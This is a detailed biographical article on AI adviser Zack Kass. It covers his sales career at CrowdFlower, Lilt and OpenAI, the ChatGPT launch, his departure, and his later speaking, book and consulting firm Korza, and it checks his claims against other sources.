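# Zack Kass: from early OpenAI go-to-market lead to AI futurist

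## Who is Zack Kass, and what did he do before OpenAI?

Zack Kass is an adviser, public speaker and author on artificial intelligence. He led go-to-market at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023, and had sold AI before that, when most companies did not yet want it. He wrote about his decision to leave in a 2023 Fortune commentary, *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution*. Since leaving, he has explained AI to executives and the public, most recently in a book published in January 2026.

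Go-to-market is the part of a company that brings a product to customers, which in Kass's case meant sales, partnerships and customer support. At OpenAI the product was access to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Business customers typically used these models through an API, a connection that let their own software use a model without hosting it. Kass started earlier in the supply chain, in data labelling, where people mark examples, such as by naming what a photo shows, so that a model can learn from them.

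Kass has a degree from the University of California, Berkeley, and has described what he studied in two ways. He told Info-Tech, a technology research firm, "I studied history at Berkeley." In a 2026 podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Zack Kass*, he said the degree was in history and computer science, and cited both subjects as grounds for calling himself a "credible realist" about AI. The University of Virginia's profile *Zack Kass* lists a B.A. from Berkeley without naming a subject, which fits either account because Berkeley also awards a B.A. in computer science.

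The only dated list of his jobs comes from Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for him.

| Year | Position | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Senior account executive | CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight) |
| 2012 | Director of sales | CrowdFlower |
| 2013 | Vice president of sales and customer success | CrowdFlower |
| 2015 | Director of enterprise sales | Mixpanel |
| 2017 | Adviser | Lilt |
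| 2018 | Vice president of revenue | Lilt |
| 2021 | Adviser | Lilt |
| 2021 | Head of go-to-market | OpenAI |

Every position except the advisory roles is commercial. No company announcement, staff page or conference programme naming Kass has been found from the years before OpenAI, so the dates and promotions at CrowdFlower, Mixpanel and Lilt remain unconfirmed. In Modern CTO's *Launching ChatGPT with Zack Kass, Former Head GTM at OpenAI*, Kass said he moved from CrowdFlower to Lilt to OpenAI. This matches the order the agency gives, but he gave no years and left out Mixpanel.

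The companies' histories are at least compatible with the list. Finovate's *CrowdFlower Rebrands as Figure Eight* dates the company's founding to 2009, which would put Kass there in its first year. According to the same article, Lukas Biewald, the founder whom Kass calls his first boss, ran the company until early 2015, the year Kass apparently moved to Mixpanel. CrowdFlower became Figure Eight only in April 2018. If the agency's dates are right, Kass never worked for a company called Figure Eight, although his biographies usually use that name.

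### Selling labelled data at CrowdFlower

Kass told Modern CTO that CrowdFlower grew out of a problem in web search. Its founders, he said, had been search scientists at Yahoo when the field was changing how it measured the quality of results. The older measure, precision, is the share of returned pages that are relevant. The newer one, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), also accounts for how relevant each page is and how high it appears. A common version divides each page's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1) and adds up the results, so a page graded 3 contributes 3 points in first place and 1.5 in third.

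Kass said that supplying those grades required "humans at massive scale", and that Biewald built a kind of front page for the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Kass calls the resulting company "the first Scale AI, basically", referring to the better-known data-labelling firm that came later.

Search grading was one of several uses. A company profile in Vator's *Canvas leads $12.5M round in CrowdFlower* advertised product categorisation, checking business leads and content creation. Some of that is outsourced office work that need not be used to train a model. After the company appeared at a trade show in September 2014, Finovate's *CrowdFlower Helps Businesses Harness Online Data Workers* described a more specialised business, a platform for data scientists to collect, clean and label data. CrowdFlower had more than 80 employees and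 more than 5 million online workers, whom it called contributors.

A customer started a job by uploading a file, with one item of data per row, and writing the question that workers would answer about each row. *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021), a step-by-step guide for researchers, describes the next decisions. The customer could open the job to contributors worldwide or send a link to in-house staff. The customer could filter outside workers by country, language and level of experience; a higher level meant better work from a smaller pool. The customer then chose how many rows to put on each page, what to pay per page, and how many separate answers, or "judgments", to collect for each row. The default was three, so a file of 10,000 photos needed 30,000 answers.

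Customers could not supervise these workers directly, so the platform tested them. Each job needed a set of test questions, rows for which the customer had already supplied the right answer and the reason for it. By default, every page of work contained one test question. If a job had at least as many test questions as rows on a page, workers first had to pass a quiz made up entirely of test questions. Anyone who failed was not paid and could not attempt that job again.

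Workers who passed kept getting test questions mixed in with the ordinary rows, without knowing which were which. Their accuracy on the test questions became their "trust" score. According to DialPort's *Crowdflower*, a short description of the service, the system removed workers who became untrusted and disregarded all their work on the job. Customers could also set a minimum time per page, to catch people who clicked without reading, and a rule against workers who chose one answer suspiciously often.

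The final step combined several workers' answers into one label. Appen, which later bought Figure Eight, documents the method in *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*. The system calculates each answer's confidence score by adding up the trust scores of the workers who chose it, then dividing by the total trust score of everyone who answered the row. The answer with the highest confidence score becomes the label.

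Suppose three workers must decide whether a post is violent. Worker A, with a trust score of 0.95, answers "violent". Workers B and C, with scores of 0.75 and 0.70, answer "not violent". Their combined trust is 1.45 out of a total of 2.40, so "not violent" gets a confidence of 0.60 and "violent" gets 0.40. The label is "not violent", even though the most reliable worker disagreed.

The weighting cannot change the outcome in a case like this. If the customer requires at least 70 per cent accuracy, any two workers who agree have a combined trust of at least 1.4, while a lone dissenter has at most 1. The weights affect only the confidence attached to the label. They matter more when votes are tied. The platform had an option to collect more judgments automatically when workers disagreed. Suppose a fourth worker, with a trust score of 0.85, also answers "violent". The vote is now two against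 two, with a combined trust of 1.80 for "violent" and 1.45 for "not violent", so the label changes to "violent" with a confidence of only 0.55.

All of this depends on the customer's test answers being right. A careful worker who disagrees with a mistaken test answer looks unreliable and may be excluded. According to Appen's *Judgment Overcollection FAQ*, a help page that still refers to Figure Eight, when a customer corrects a test answer, the system recalculates the trust scores and some excluded workers become trusted again. Their old answers then count, which can leave a row with more judgments than the customer ordered. In jobs without the opening quiz, workers could also judge many rows before they had seen enough test questions for anyone to know how good they were.

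The guide and the help pages date from after Kass's years at the company, and individual settings may have changed. But DialPort's account, which uses the older name, describes the same core features of hidden tests, removal of untrusted workers, and answers weighted by trust.

Kass was therefore selling assurance about work done by strangers. *CrowdFlower*, a student essay on a Harvard site, reports that customers set their own price for each unit of data and that the company added a commission of roughly 20 per cent. A higher price attracted more workers and finished the job sooner. The essay also says the company's success could eventually reduce demand for its product, because models trained on this data need less human help as they improve. Any such reduction would have been gradual, because new applications kept requiring new labels.

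### From product analytics to machine translation

Kass's next employer, Mixpanel, was in a different business. It sells analytics software that shows companies how people use their products. *Data Analytics for the Mobile Web* (Levine, 2012), an investor's post on the company, described a service that collected 4 billion "actions" a month, each an event that a user triggers in a mobile app. At that point Mixpanel had won its customers by word of mouth, without a sales operation. Three years later Kass was its director of enterprise sales, which suggests that the company had by then turned to large customers, who seldom buy through word of mouth alone. Mixpanel now advertises AI features, including in its recent job notice *Senior Account Executive, Vertical Accounts*, but the business Levine described recorded and analysed behaviour.

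Kass returned to AI through Lilt (now styled LILT). Its founders, Spence Green and John DeNero, met while working on Google Translate and incorporated the company in March 2015, according to the history on its website. Kass remembers both as Stanford researchers, but the company's history places them at Stanford and Berkeley. Machine translation at the time fell short of the standard that large businesses needed. A wrong word in a contract or safety manual can be expensive, and a customer who cannot read the target language cannot easily spot it.

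Neural machine translation uses a network trained on many sentences paired with their translations. The network converts the source sentence into numbers that represent its words in context, then produces the translation one word at a time. Each prediction depends on both the source sentence and the words already written, so if a person changes a word, the model can keep the change and predict the rest of the sentence again.

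Lilt built its product around this kind of cooperation. In *Lilt CEO Spence Green Talks Removing Language Barriers in Business*, Finkle describes predictive typing software that offers suggestions to professional translators as they work. For example, the software might translate a German sentence as "The contract ends in March." If the translator knows that the client prefers "agreement" and types "The agreement", the software might then suggest "expires in March" to complete the sentence. The translator can accept that or keep typing. The software saves time on routine phrasing, but the translator remains responsible for every sentence.

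Lilt's customers bought the finished translation. In a company description on Intel's website, Lilt said it provided both language services and technology, and had its own community of translators. On Modern CTO, Kass called this "AI-enabled services" and described it as a workaround, because companies that would not have bought a model were willing to buy translation, and the model made the translation cheaper to produce. CrowdFlower had similarly advertised a fully managed service in its early years. In both jobs, Kass sold work that people and software produced together.

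He also said that he was "one of the first people to sell large language models" at Lilt, which is true only if the term is used loosely. Neural translation systems predict text word by word, as GPT-3 does, but those of that period learned one task from paired sentences. "Large language model" usually refers to systems like GPT-3, which learned from general text and could attempt many tasks on request. The claim that he had experience selling AI to businesses when few people did is better supported. He said this experience led him to OpenAI when the company's head of applied work asked Biewald whether he knew anyone who could sell AI, and Biewald suggested Kass.

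### "14 years in AI"

Biographies of Kass nearly always state how long he has worked in AI. The International Bar Association's *Paris 2023 Keynote Speaker* (2023) described him as "at the vanguard of AI for the last 14-years". That count starts in 2009, when he joined CrowdFlower according to the agency's list, so it covers his whole career up to 2023, including Mixpanel.

By the agency's dates, the 14 years include about six at CrowdFlower, three between Kass's start at Mixpanel and his full-time post at Lilt, three at Lilt and two at OpenAI. The list gives years without months, so each figure could be off by a year, and Kass was already advising Lilt for part of the Mixpanel period. Without Mixpanel, the total is about 11 years. Whether all six CrowdFlower years count depends on the definition of AI work. Labelled data is essential to machine learning, and Kass's search-ranking example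 is a real case of it, but checking sales leads is harder to include. Counting only companies whose main product ran on a language or translation model gives about five years, starting in 2018.

Biographies also differ in how they describe Kass's experience. Data Day's *Zack Kass*, a conference biography, credits him with 14 years in "emerging technology" in its summary but over 14 years in AI in its main text. The first description easily includes his time at Mixpanel. Later biographies have raised the number as time has passed. NSB's *Zack Kass*, from another speakers' agency, gives "over 15 years in AI", and Augment's *Zack Kass* has him "shaping the future of artificial intelligence" for 16. Kass himself claimed "16 years of applied AI experience" on Modern CTO, so the count is not merely an agency's embellishment. Clayco's *Zack Kass*, on the site of a construction company he advises,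 gives no number but places his "entire career at the frontier of the field", which is hard to reconcile with selling product analytics. Jon Krohn, the host of Super Data Science's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance, with Zack Kass* (2026), introduced him with "more than a decade", which the agency's dates support even without the Mixpanel years.

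## What did Kass do at OpenAI, and why did he leave?

Kass joined OpenAI in 2021 and had left by August 2023. His job was to get other companies to use OpenAI's language models, and to build the teams that dealt with customers in sales, partnerships and solutions. Solutions staff help customers work out what to do with the product. Most of the detail about his part comes from Kass himself. No OpenAI page or press report from his time there that names him has been found, but some of his account can be checked against interviews with Aliisa Rosenthal, a former colleague.

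Kass gave the year on a podcast, The Mello Millionaire's *AI Will Change Your Life Faster Than You Think* (2025), and said he joined as "the first business hire". The operation was so small that customer support emails went to his inbox. Kass has said he was about the 90th employee, and Clayco says he was among the first 100.

He is less reliable on what OpenAI was selling when he arrived. He told The Mello Millionaire that he joined around the launch of GPT-3, and he told Modern CTO that the call to his old boss Biewald came just before it. But OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June 2020, at least six months before he could have started. He may be thinking of 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for GPT-3 and let anyone in a supported country sign up.

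Kass's title at OpenAI was almost certainly head of go-to-market, or something close to it. The only source that differs is *The Future Is Now* (2023), an interview by the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce, where a bracketed editor's note gives his former title as "Futurist". Kass did not confirm this in his answer. He called futurist "an elevated title" that he was sometimes sheepish about using, then listed the sales, marketing, partnerships, solutions and programmes he had built at OpenAI. The note is probably a mistake, since the article's introduction treats "AI Futurist" as his description of himself.

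### Selling GPT-3

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so customers showed it what to do by giving examples. To sort complaints by department, a developer might write out three complaints, each followed by the right department, then add a fourth and let the model fill in the department. The same model could handle very different tasks this way, but an executive had to think of a use first, then pay developers to build it.

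Kass told The Mello Millionaire that he and a colleague, Boris Power, tried to sell this to chief executives in person. They would demonstrate GPT-3 on a laptop for about 45 minutes, after which the executives asked whether that was all and bought nothing. At first they blamed the executives for being behind the times, but then they decided that GPT-3 was too slow, too expensive and not good enough to change a business result. So they started ending the demonstration by closing the laptop and asking the executives to imagine a model that was far better, faster and cheaper. Kass traces the idea behind "Unmetered Intelligence", a paper he wrote while at OpenAI, to this pitch.

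In a January 2026 talk, he put it more strongly, saying that "no one was using" GPT-3, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Santa Barbara native and former OpenAI alum Zack Kass embraces the future* (2026). That is an exaggeration. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Applications show curiosity rather than use, but Kass himself says the company had $2 million in revenue when he joined.

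Rosenthal, who became head of sales in June 2022, was more precise in an early 2024 VentureBeat interview with Goldman. When she arrived, she said, AI was limited to "experimental groups, beta projects, and small startups". One of OpenAI's original big customers was Jasper, a startup that had built its own application on OpenAI's models. So developers and startups were buying, but the large companies Kass was travelling to see mostly were not.

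### GPT-3.5 and the chat window

Kass says that GPT-3.5 did not bring in those companies either. He emphasizes how long it was available before ChatGPT, though the length he gives varies. He told Modern CTO that OpenAI released it in June 2022, "four months, or a little more" before ChatGPT, and told McIntire School of Commerce that the gap was six months.

On 15 March 2022, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-3 and its programming model, Codex, according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* gave the new text model's name as text-davinci-002 and said the price was unchanged. OpenAI launched nothing under the name GPT-3.5 at that time, and only later classed text-davinci-002 as part of the GPT-3.5 series. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update.

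Reports of Kass's talks add to the confusion about the order of events. Pacific Coast Business Times places the launch of GPT-3 "months before" ChatGPT, but the API had been available for more than two years by then. Kass's underlying point still holds. When ChatGPT launched, a close relative of the model behind it had been on sale for over eight months, and large companies had taken little notice. Genesis Accelerator's *The Launch OpenAI Never Planned*, an account of a talk Rosenthal gave to startup founders, reports her figure for the gap as nine months, which fits the March release better than either of Kass's figures.

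Kass and Rosenthal disagree about what ChatGPT was for. Kass told Modern CTO that OpenAI wanted to show people what the API could do, so that more of them would use it. Rosenthal told Goldman that it was "a side project" to collect data and feedback on GPT-3.5 while the company concentrated on GPT-4. She also told the founders that an executive messaged her the night before the launch to say it shouldn't really affect her team. OpenAI could have wanted both things, but if it had planned ChatGPT mainly to win API customers, it would be odd to give the head of sales one evening's notice.

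Once ChatGPT was released, executives could try the technology themselves or have an employee show it to them, without a salesman's demonstration. ChatGPT had about a million users within a week. Kass concluded from this that the application layer, the part of a product people use directly, matters at least as much as the underlying model. He calls this one of his three epiphanies at OpenAI. He advises anyone unsure what to build to make something people can use without greatly changing their behaviour.

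Rosenthal came to the same view. She told Goldman (2026, *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC*) that in her second week she asked Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, why OpenAI had no application, and he replied, "Should we?" She said that ChatGPT, which came out about six months later, turned OpenAI into something senior executives could understand.

Two people who sold the product agree on this, which is some evidence for it, but the episode does not isolate the effect of the interface, because other things changed at the same time, including the model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further for conversation. People held conversations with the chatbot and ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly. Kass calls the result "slightly" more suited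 to dialogue, which may understate the change, since a person who had never written a prompt could now just ask a question.

ChatGPT was also free, while companies paid for the API by the amount of text they processed. OpenAI had presented the March model as another version of GPT-3, so an executive who had seen a disappointing demonstration in 2021 had little reason to look again. Kass himself says GPT-3 was too weak and too expensive, so his lesson about interfaces can apply only to the months after March 2022.

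### Selling after ChatGPT

Demand then exceeded what the sales team could handle. Genesis Accelerator reports that Rosenthal had five people, one of them on leave, while thousands of companies tried to reach her by email, voicemail, text and LinkedIn. OpenAI left most of the enquiries unanswered and did not properly collect the companies' details.

Some of this interest was worth little. One large company offered to sign a $20 million deal on the spot, with no use in mind, because it wanted to issue a press release. Rosenthal pushed back because OpenAI earned its API revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A customer with no use for the model would use few tokens and could still take up a lot of staff time. Her first big corporate customer had consumed 90 per cent of her team's resources. She began ranking prospects by how many tokens they would use and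 how hard they were to work with.

Kass also says that ChatGPT "still didn't sell itself". He tells people who ask how to take a product to market not to learn it from OpenAI, which he calls "an anomaly". The customer he described most fully in August 2023 was Morgan Stanley, which had built a tool for its wealth advisers. It might draft a reply to a client, or catch errors in one an adviser had written late in the evening. Kass suggested that an adviser who looked after $25 million might then manage $50 million. Although those amounts were hypothetical, his pitch had changed since the GPT-3 demonstrations, because he could now point to a job, a user and a possible gain.

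Kass had mainly sold the API to businesses. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version made for companies, launched after he had left. Rosenthal dates the launch to early September 2023 and says that hundreds of companies signed up very quickly.

### How big was the job?

Rosenthal may have been OpenAI's first head of sales, but she was not its "first commercial hire", as Goldman calls her in her 2026 article. Kass had joined before her, in 2021, and Goldman mentions in the same sentence that "a couple of sales reps" were already at work when Rosenthal arrived. Two years before the article, Rosenthal had told Goldman that she joined a go-to-market organisation of "probably 15 people or so".

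Kass's claim to be the "first business hire" is harder to test. Nothing contradicts it directly, and it is consistent with his having answered the support email. But OpenAI had been selling the API since June 2020 and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, so someone was already handling commercial work before he joined. He may mean that he was the first person hired specifically to sell.

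Kass and Rosenthal have both given figures for OpenAI's size. Some of his appear in Info-Tech Research Group's *Former OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, and some of hers come from a talk summarised in Peak XV's *How OpenAI went from $10M to $10B ARR*.

| When | Figure | Given by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, when Kass joined | $2 million in revenue | Kass | Modern CTO |
| Release of GPT-3.5 | 90 employees in the whole company | Kass | Info-Tech Research Group |
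| June 2022, when Rosenthal joined | About 15 people in go-to-market | Rosenthal | Goldman |
| June 2022 | About 200 employees, 2 sales representatives, $5 million in revenue | Rosenthal | Genesis Accelerator |
| Start of Rosenthal's expansion | 4 sales representatives, about $10 million in annual revenue | Rosenthal | Peak XV |
| November 2022, launch of ChatGPT | 130 employees in the whole company | Kass | Info-Tech Research Group |
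| November 2022 | About 30 people in go-to-market | Rosenthal | Goldman |
| 2023, when Kass left | $2 billion in revenue | Kass | Modern CTO |
| Early 2024 | Almost 150 people in go-to-market | Rosenthal | Goldman |
| By the time Rosenthal left | More than 300 people in go-to-market | Rosenthal | Goldman |

Rosenthal's numbers are not perfectly consistent, but most of the differences disappear when sales is counted separately from the wider go-to-market group. For example, five people in sales and 30 in go-to-market can both be right for November 2022.

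The headcounts for the whole company are harder to reconcile. If OpenAI had about 200 employees in June 2022, it is unlikely to have had 130 that November. Kass's figure of 90 employees at the release of GPT-3.5 also seems inconsistent with his being about the 90th employee a year or so earlier. He was making a point about how much small teams can do, and he may have been remembering the company's size when he joined.

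The go-to-market team had about 15 people in mid-2022, presumably fewer in Kass's first months, and about 30 when ChatGPT came out. It was growing quickly when he left and probably had between 30 and 150 people. It had more than 300 only later, under Rosenthal. The University of Virginia's profile credits Kass with "leading large teams" over his career, but that does not fit most of his time at OpenAI.

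Kass says revenue grew from $2 million to $2 billion, but he does not say whether the larger figure is money received over a year or one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. By Rosenthal's figures, revenue was still only $5 million to $10 million around the middle of 2022, after years of demonstrations. Almost all the growth therefore came in Kass's last year or so, when ChatGPT was bringing customers to OpenAI unprompted and he helped turn that demand into business.

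It is also unclear how he and Rosenthal divided the work. Neither of Goldman's articles mentions Kass. By early 2024 Rosenthal was running go-to-market and reporting to Lightcap, so she may have taken over Kass's duties, but neither she nor Kass says so.

### Leaving OpenAI

The month Kass left OpenAI is not on record. The earliest evidence that he had left is his August 2023 interview with the McIntire School of Commerce, in which he spoke of "having built" OpenAI's go-to-market and said he now spent most of his time talking to politicians, regulators and executives. Two other sources do not help to date his departure. He told Modern CTO that he had helped launch GPT-4o, among other products, but OpenAI released it in May 2024. The International Bar Association still described him as responsible for OpenAI's sales at the end of October 2023, after he had announced his departure in print.

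That announcement was his Fortune commentary of 22 September 2023. Kass wrote that to shape the course of AI he had "stepped out of its innovative epicenter to join the broader discourse". He argued that AI was already useful in banking, manufacturing and retail, but that only half of the chief executives in an Ernst & Young survey had begun to adopt it. He warned that companies that waited risked becoming obsolete, and that small businesses that thought themselves safe might be in the most danger. He accepted that some jobs would disappear and expected new ones to replace them, as after the Industrial Revolution. He felt a duty to help businesses and local governments through the change. The argument was also convenient for someone starting out as an adviser, since it gave companies reasons to hurry and to seek help.

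In a January 2026 podcast interview, Kass said instead that he had taken a sabbatical because of exhaustion and family illness, and did not return.

The two explanations are compatible, because a sabbatical can account for why he stopped work and the strategic choice he described in Fortune for why he did not go back. But a sabbatical suggests that he had no such strategy in mind when he stopped. This later account has some support from 2023, when he told the McIntire School that he was "finding balance in my life" and that people worked far too much. A sabbatical might also explain why the date of his departure is so vague, since he could have stopped working well before he formally resigned.

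Neither explanation involves a dispute over safety. Kass wrote in Fortune of "cautioning against missteps", but he named none at OpenAI and said his optimism was "unshaken". A month earlier he had praised the "huge teams" working on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

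## What has Kass done since leaving OpenAI?

Kass began his second career by giving speeches. On 20 October 2023 he gave the keynote, "Towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence), at an AI forum at the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce. He told the audience that the world was not ready for what was coming. According to the school's *Keys to the Future of AI*, government policy was the obstacle to progress that worried him most. He favoured regulation, but wanted governments to help companies adopt AI first.

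By the end of the month he was a keynote speaker for the International Bar Association in Paris. The association said he had "personally orchestrated" AI strategies at some of the world's largest organisations and governments. He had probably been independent for only a few months, so most of that work must have been part of his job at OpenAI.

In August 2023, Kass told the McIntire School of Commerce that he had "political aspirations" because the world was about to change so much. There is no sign that anything came of them. His later biographies mention no candidacy, campaign or government post, which a speakers' agency would have good reason to advertise. In an interview with Jorgenson, *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, he complained that leaders no longer win elections by offering a vision.

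### Academic and advisory posts

After the Virginia keynote, the university's McIntire School of Commerce appointed Kass an executive-in-residence for 2024. According to the school's *AI Futurist Zack Kass Joins UVA McIntire as Executive-in-Residence*, he was to join its AI task force, give guest lectures, advise students on their careers and develop a short online course on using generative AI early in a career. It is unclear whether the course ever ran. The University of Virginia's profile still lists him as an executive-in-residence, without dates.

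Two other organisations list him on their own websites. Conservation International, an environmental charity, calls him its "Lui-Walton Technical Fellow", although his agencies use the title "AI for Conservation Fellow". Clayco, a construction company, lists him on its board of advisors. Neither website describes what he does in the role.

The evidence for his work with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is weaker. Clayco, the research firm Gartner and the agency Hi Cue Speakers all say he is "studying the future of work and intelligence" with that university and the University of Virginia. The shared wording suggests they copied a single text, probably supplied by Kass or his staff. None of them gives his job title, a department or a publication. A biography on Modern CTO's podcast page *What Will Usher in the Next Renaissance with Zack Kass* says he also chairs an AI advisory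 council at Ruder Finn, a communications agency.

### Corporate clients

Most of his biographies name Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley and the drug maker Amgen as clients. The one on Modern CTO lists Samsung instead of Amgen. Hello Partner's *Zack Kass, Former-OpenAI, Talks AI Futures & the Wounds of Social Media*, a trade report on a 2024 speech, mentions Coca-Cola and Morgan Stanley. All these names come from Kass's side rather than from the companies, and nobody explains whether his work for Coca-Cola or Amgen was months of strategy work, an afternoon with the board or something in between.

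Morgan Stanley is a special case because it was already an OpenAI customer. The bank's tool for wealth advisers came out of that relationship, so it is not evidence of independent consulting. The University of Virginia's profile describes Kass as "still" advising all three companies, right after describing how he advised executives while at OpenAI. That suggests he kept some of these relationships when he left. What he has done for the bank since then is not public.

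Kass offers consulting through BigSpeak, one of his speaking agencies. Its page *AI Consulting with Zack Kass* advertises help from him and a "hand-picked team" with long-term strategy, large decisions, efficiency and "driving adoption".

Speaking remains the most visible part of his work. In September 2024 he addressed CJU24, a marketing conference in his home town of Santa Barbara, and called it the proudest moment of his career. In January 2026 he spoke there again, for nearly two hours, to a packed Granada Theatre. Jorgenson says that Kass gets standing ovations at business conferences, where they are rare. Kass credited good storytelling and said audiences were tired of hating things. He said he speaks "not as an oracle, but almost as a narrator", and often admits that he doesn't know. Hi Cue Speakers is already selling his talks for 2027.

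### The book

Wiley published Kass's book *The Next RenAIssance: AI and the Expansion of Human Potential* on 13 January 2026. Kass had wanted to call it "Unmetered Intelligence", his term for a future in which machine reasoning is so cheap and plentiful that people use it like a utility. He told Super Data Science that the publisher objected because it thought most people would not understand the phrase, though it might eventually catch on.

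The book is for lay readers. Kass told that podcast's technically minded audience that he had written it "for your mom", and he told Jorgenson that he had written it for his own mother, not for his former colleagues at OpenAI. One of his prized possessions is a photograph of a book club of retired women in Napa who read it together. On Modern CTO, however, he said that he first wrote to find out which of his ideas he could defend, and decided that the book was for parents only after becoming one. In the introduction to *The Next Renaissance*, Kass (2026) addresses parents as well as people who lead companies, classrooms and communities.

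He also told Modern CTO that he had dropped a planned section on manufacturing and robotics because it contradicted another chapter, which implied that laws and infrastructure would keep the physical world from changing quickly.

According to one reader's summary of the epilogue on the book's Goodreads page, Kass had employed two ghostwriters but decided ten days before the final deadline that the manuscript had missed its mark, then rewrote nearly all of it with a technical editor and AI. Another reader understood the ending to mean that AI had helped map the structure while people kept control of the voice. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't establish how much of the final text a model drafted.

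Professional reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews' *The Next Renaissance* called it "guardedly optimistic" and "refreshing, well-crafted", praised Kass for being frank about the risks of AI and its demand for electricity and water, and offered no real criticism. I-Connect007's *Dan's Biz Bookshelf*, a column in the electronics trade press, was more enthusiastic; its reviewer had already admired Kass's keynote at the trade show APEX EXPO. Morris's blog review, *The Next RenAIssance*, was equally warm but twice gave Kass's first name as "Jack".

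The critical reviews come from ordinary readers on Goodreads and mostly concern the editing. One reader said whole sections appear twice almost word for word, and Kass sometimes seems out of his depth. Another recommended the book but found a story about a patient of Kass's father told twice within two pages, and the year 1500 printed as "1,500". The same reader thought the finance chapter barely dealt with AI. A third had enjoyed Kass's talks at work but found the book "very repetitive".

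Several readers independently reported the same fault, so it is probably real, even though the professional reviewers didn't mention it. A ten-day rewrite would explain it. But these readers were not typical. Of the 204 ratings on the page, 157 were four or five stars, and none were one star.

Its sales are harder to judge. BigSpeak's *Zack Kass Is Now a National Bestselling Author* (2026) announced that the book had entered USA Today's bestseller list at number 10 and the Los Angeles Times hardcover nonfiction list at number 6. The publicity text on the bookshop Tattered Cover's page, *The Next Renaissance*, also mentions the Publishers Weekly list but gives no position. Both sources are sales material, so the placings remain unconfirmed. BigSpeak posted its announcement eight days after publication, so it can cover only the opening sales, and it doesn't give the number of copies sold.

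Fortune, where Kass had announced his departure from OpenAI, published his second commentary ten days after his book came out. The piece was about job automation and identity.

### Korza

Kass co-founded Korza, a technology services company, with Roy Singh, formerly of the consulting firm Bain. The two had worked together on a partnership between Bain and OpenAI. Hi Cue Speakers lists Kass as co-founder and president.

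No founding date is public, but the company was new in early 2026. On Modern CTO, soon after the book's release, the host spoke of Kass "launching" it, and Kass was recruiting consultants and engineers. The biographies from Gartner and Super Data Science do not mention the company. A much earlier start is also unlikely because Bain lists work involving Singh from as late as December 2024.

Kass describes Singh as Bain's former chief AI officer, but Bain's *Roy Singh* lists his title as global head of the advanced analytics practice. It also lists more than 25 years in industry and consulting, including time as chief technology officer of two analytics companies. Singh therefore brings an engineering background that Kass lacks.

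Korza's intended customers are mid-market companies, which are smaller than corporate giants but large enough to need serious software. Kass says that such companies usually pay for the software, for a continuing subscription and for staff training. He also thinks that they may be helping a future competitor. His example is Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Firms pay Harvey a subscription while it learns how legal work is done, and it could one day open its own law firm. Korza instead aims to help each customer become "a technology company" itself.

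He describes the business as a rebuilt Bain and Accenture, or as "Palantir for the mid-market", after the data company known for working closely with its clients. He is particularly interested in family-owned firms, which he wants to protect from being bought up or driven out. Kass has not named a customer, a price or a finished project, so for now there is more evidence of his ambitions for Korza than of its business. It does change his position, however, because a services company, unlike a speaker, has to make the systems work.

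### Boardrooms and audiences

Kass's publicity relies heavily on large numbers, and those in BigSpeak's *Zack Kass' Book The Next RenAIssance Is Officially Out Today* (2026) differ from those in other biographies.

| Claim | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 250 boardrooms and about 300,000 people | Three years to January 2026 | BigSpeak |
| More than 500 boardrooms and more than 300,000 people | The past five years | Clayco |
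| Leadership teams at more than 350 Fortune 1,000 companies, and hundreds of thousands of people | Since the launch of ChatGPT | Kass |
| Leaders in 124 cities and 20 countries | Not given | Gartner |

The two boardroom figures can both be right only if the longer period includes his time at OpenAI, which he joined in 2021, five years before 2026. He would then have visited up to 250 boardrooms in roughly his first two years there, when by his own account he was mostly showing GPT-3 to executives who bought nothing. Many of those visits would have been sales calls. Clayco's page is undated, so its total may also include some meetings from later in 2026.

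Kass's own figure of 350 companies amounts to more than a third of the Fortune 1,000, the largest American companies by revenue. Over about three years, that is more than two new companies every week. Nobody could do sustained advisory work at that rate, so most of these engagements must have been a speech or a single meeting, even though Kass describes them as "working alongside" the leadership teams. The audience figure is easier to believe, since two talks a week to a thousand people each would reach 300,000 in three years.

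### Commercial interest

Kass makes money when companies take AI seriously, because they pay him to speak and advise on it and, through Korza, can now pay him to build it. He would have another stake if he still owned shares in OpenAI, but his biographies do not disclose whether he does.

Kass says he does this work because the industry needs an interpreter. At the Granada Theatre he said that it "has done a pretty bad job of explaining itself", according to Pacific Coast Business Times. He said this was because it is very hard to build frontier technology and also explain it to eight billion people, not because of bad intentions. In McKinsey's *Author Talks* he said his job was to "reframe the future-of-work argument". These motives may well be sincere, and the size of his lay audience suggests that he meets a real need. But he has also called himself "a spokesperson for an industry", which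 is hard to reconcile with BigSpeak's promise of "unbiased guidance".

He does not promote every kind of AI. On Modern CTO he doubted that people would soon want humanoid robots at home, and expected physical AI to take ten to fifteen years to improve most people's lives in an obvious way. He does not sell robots, so this scepticism does not hurt his business. In the same interview he said that training employees to use AI apps was valuable, but that companies should really be building AI into their operations "as plumbing". About two minutes later he described Korza, which sells that kind of work.

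## What does Kass argue about AI, work and risk?

Most of Kass's views on work, and the danger that worries him most, follow from unmetered intelligence, his idea that machine reasoning will become cheap enough to use like a utility.

### Unmetered intelligence

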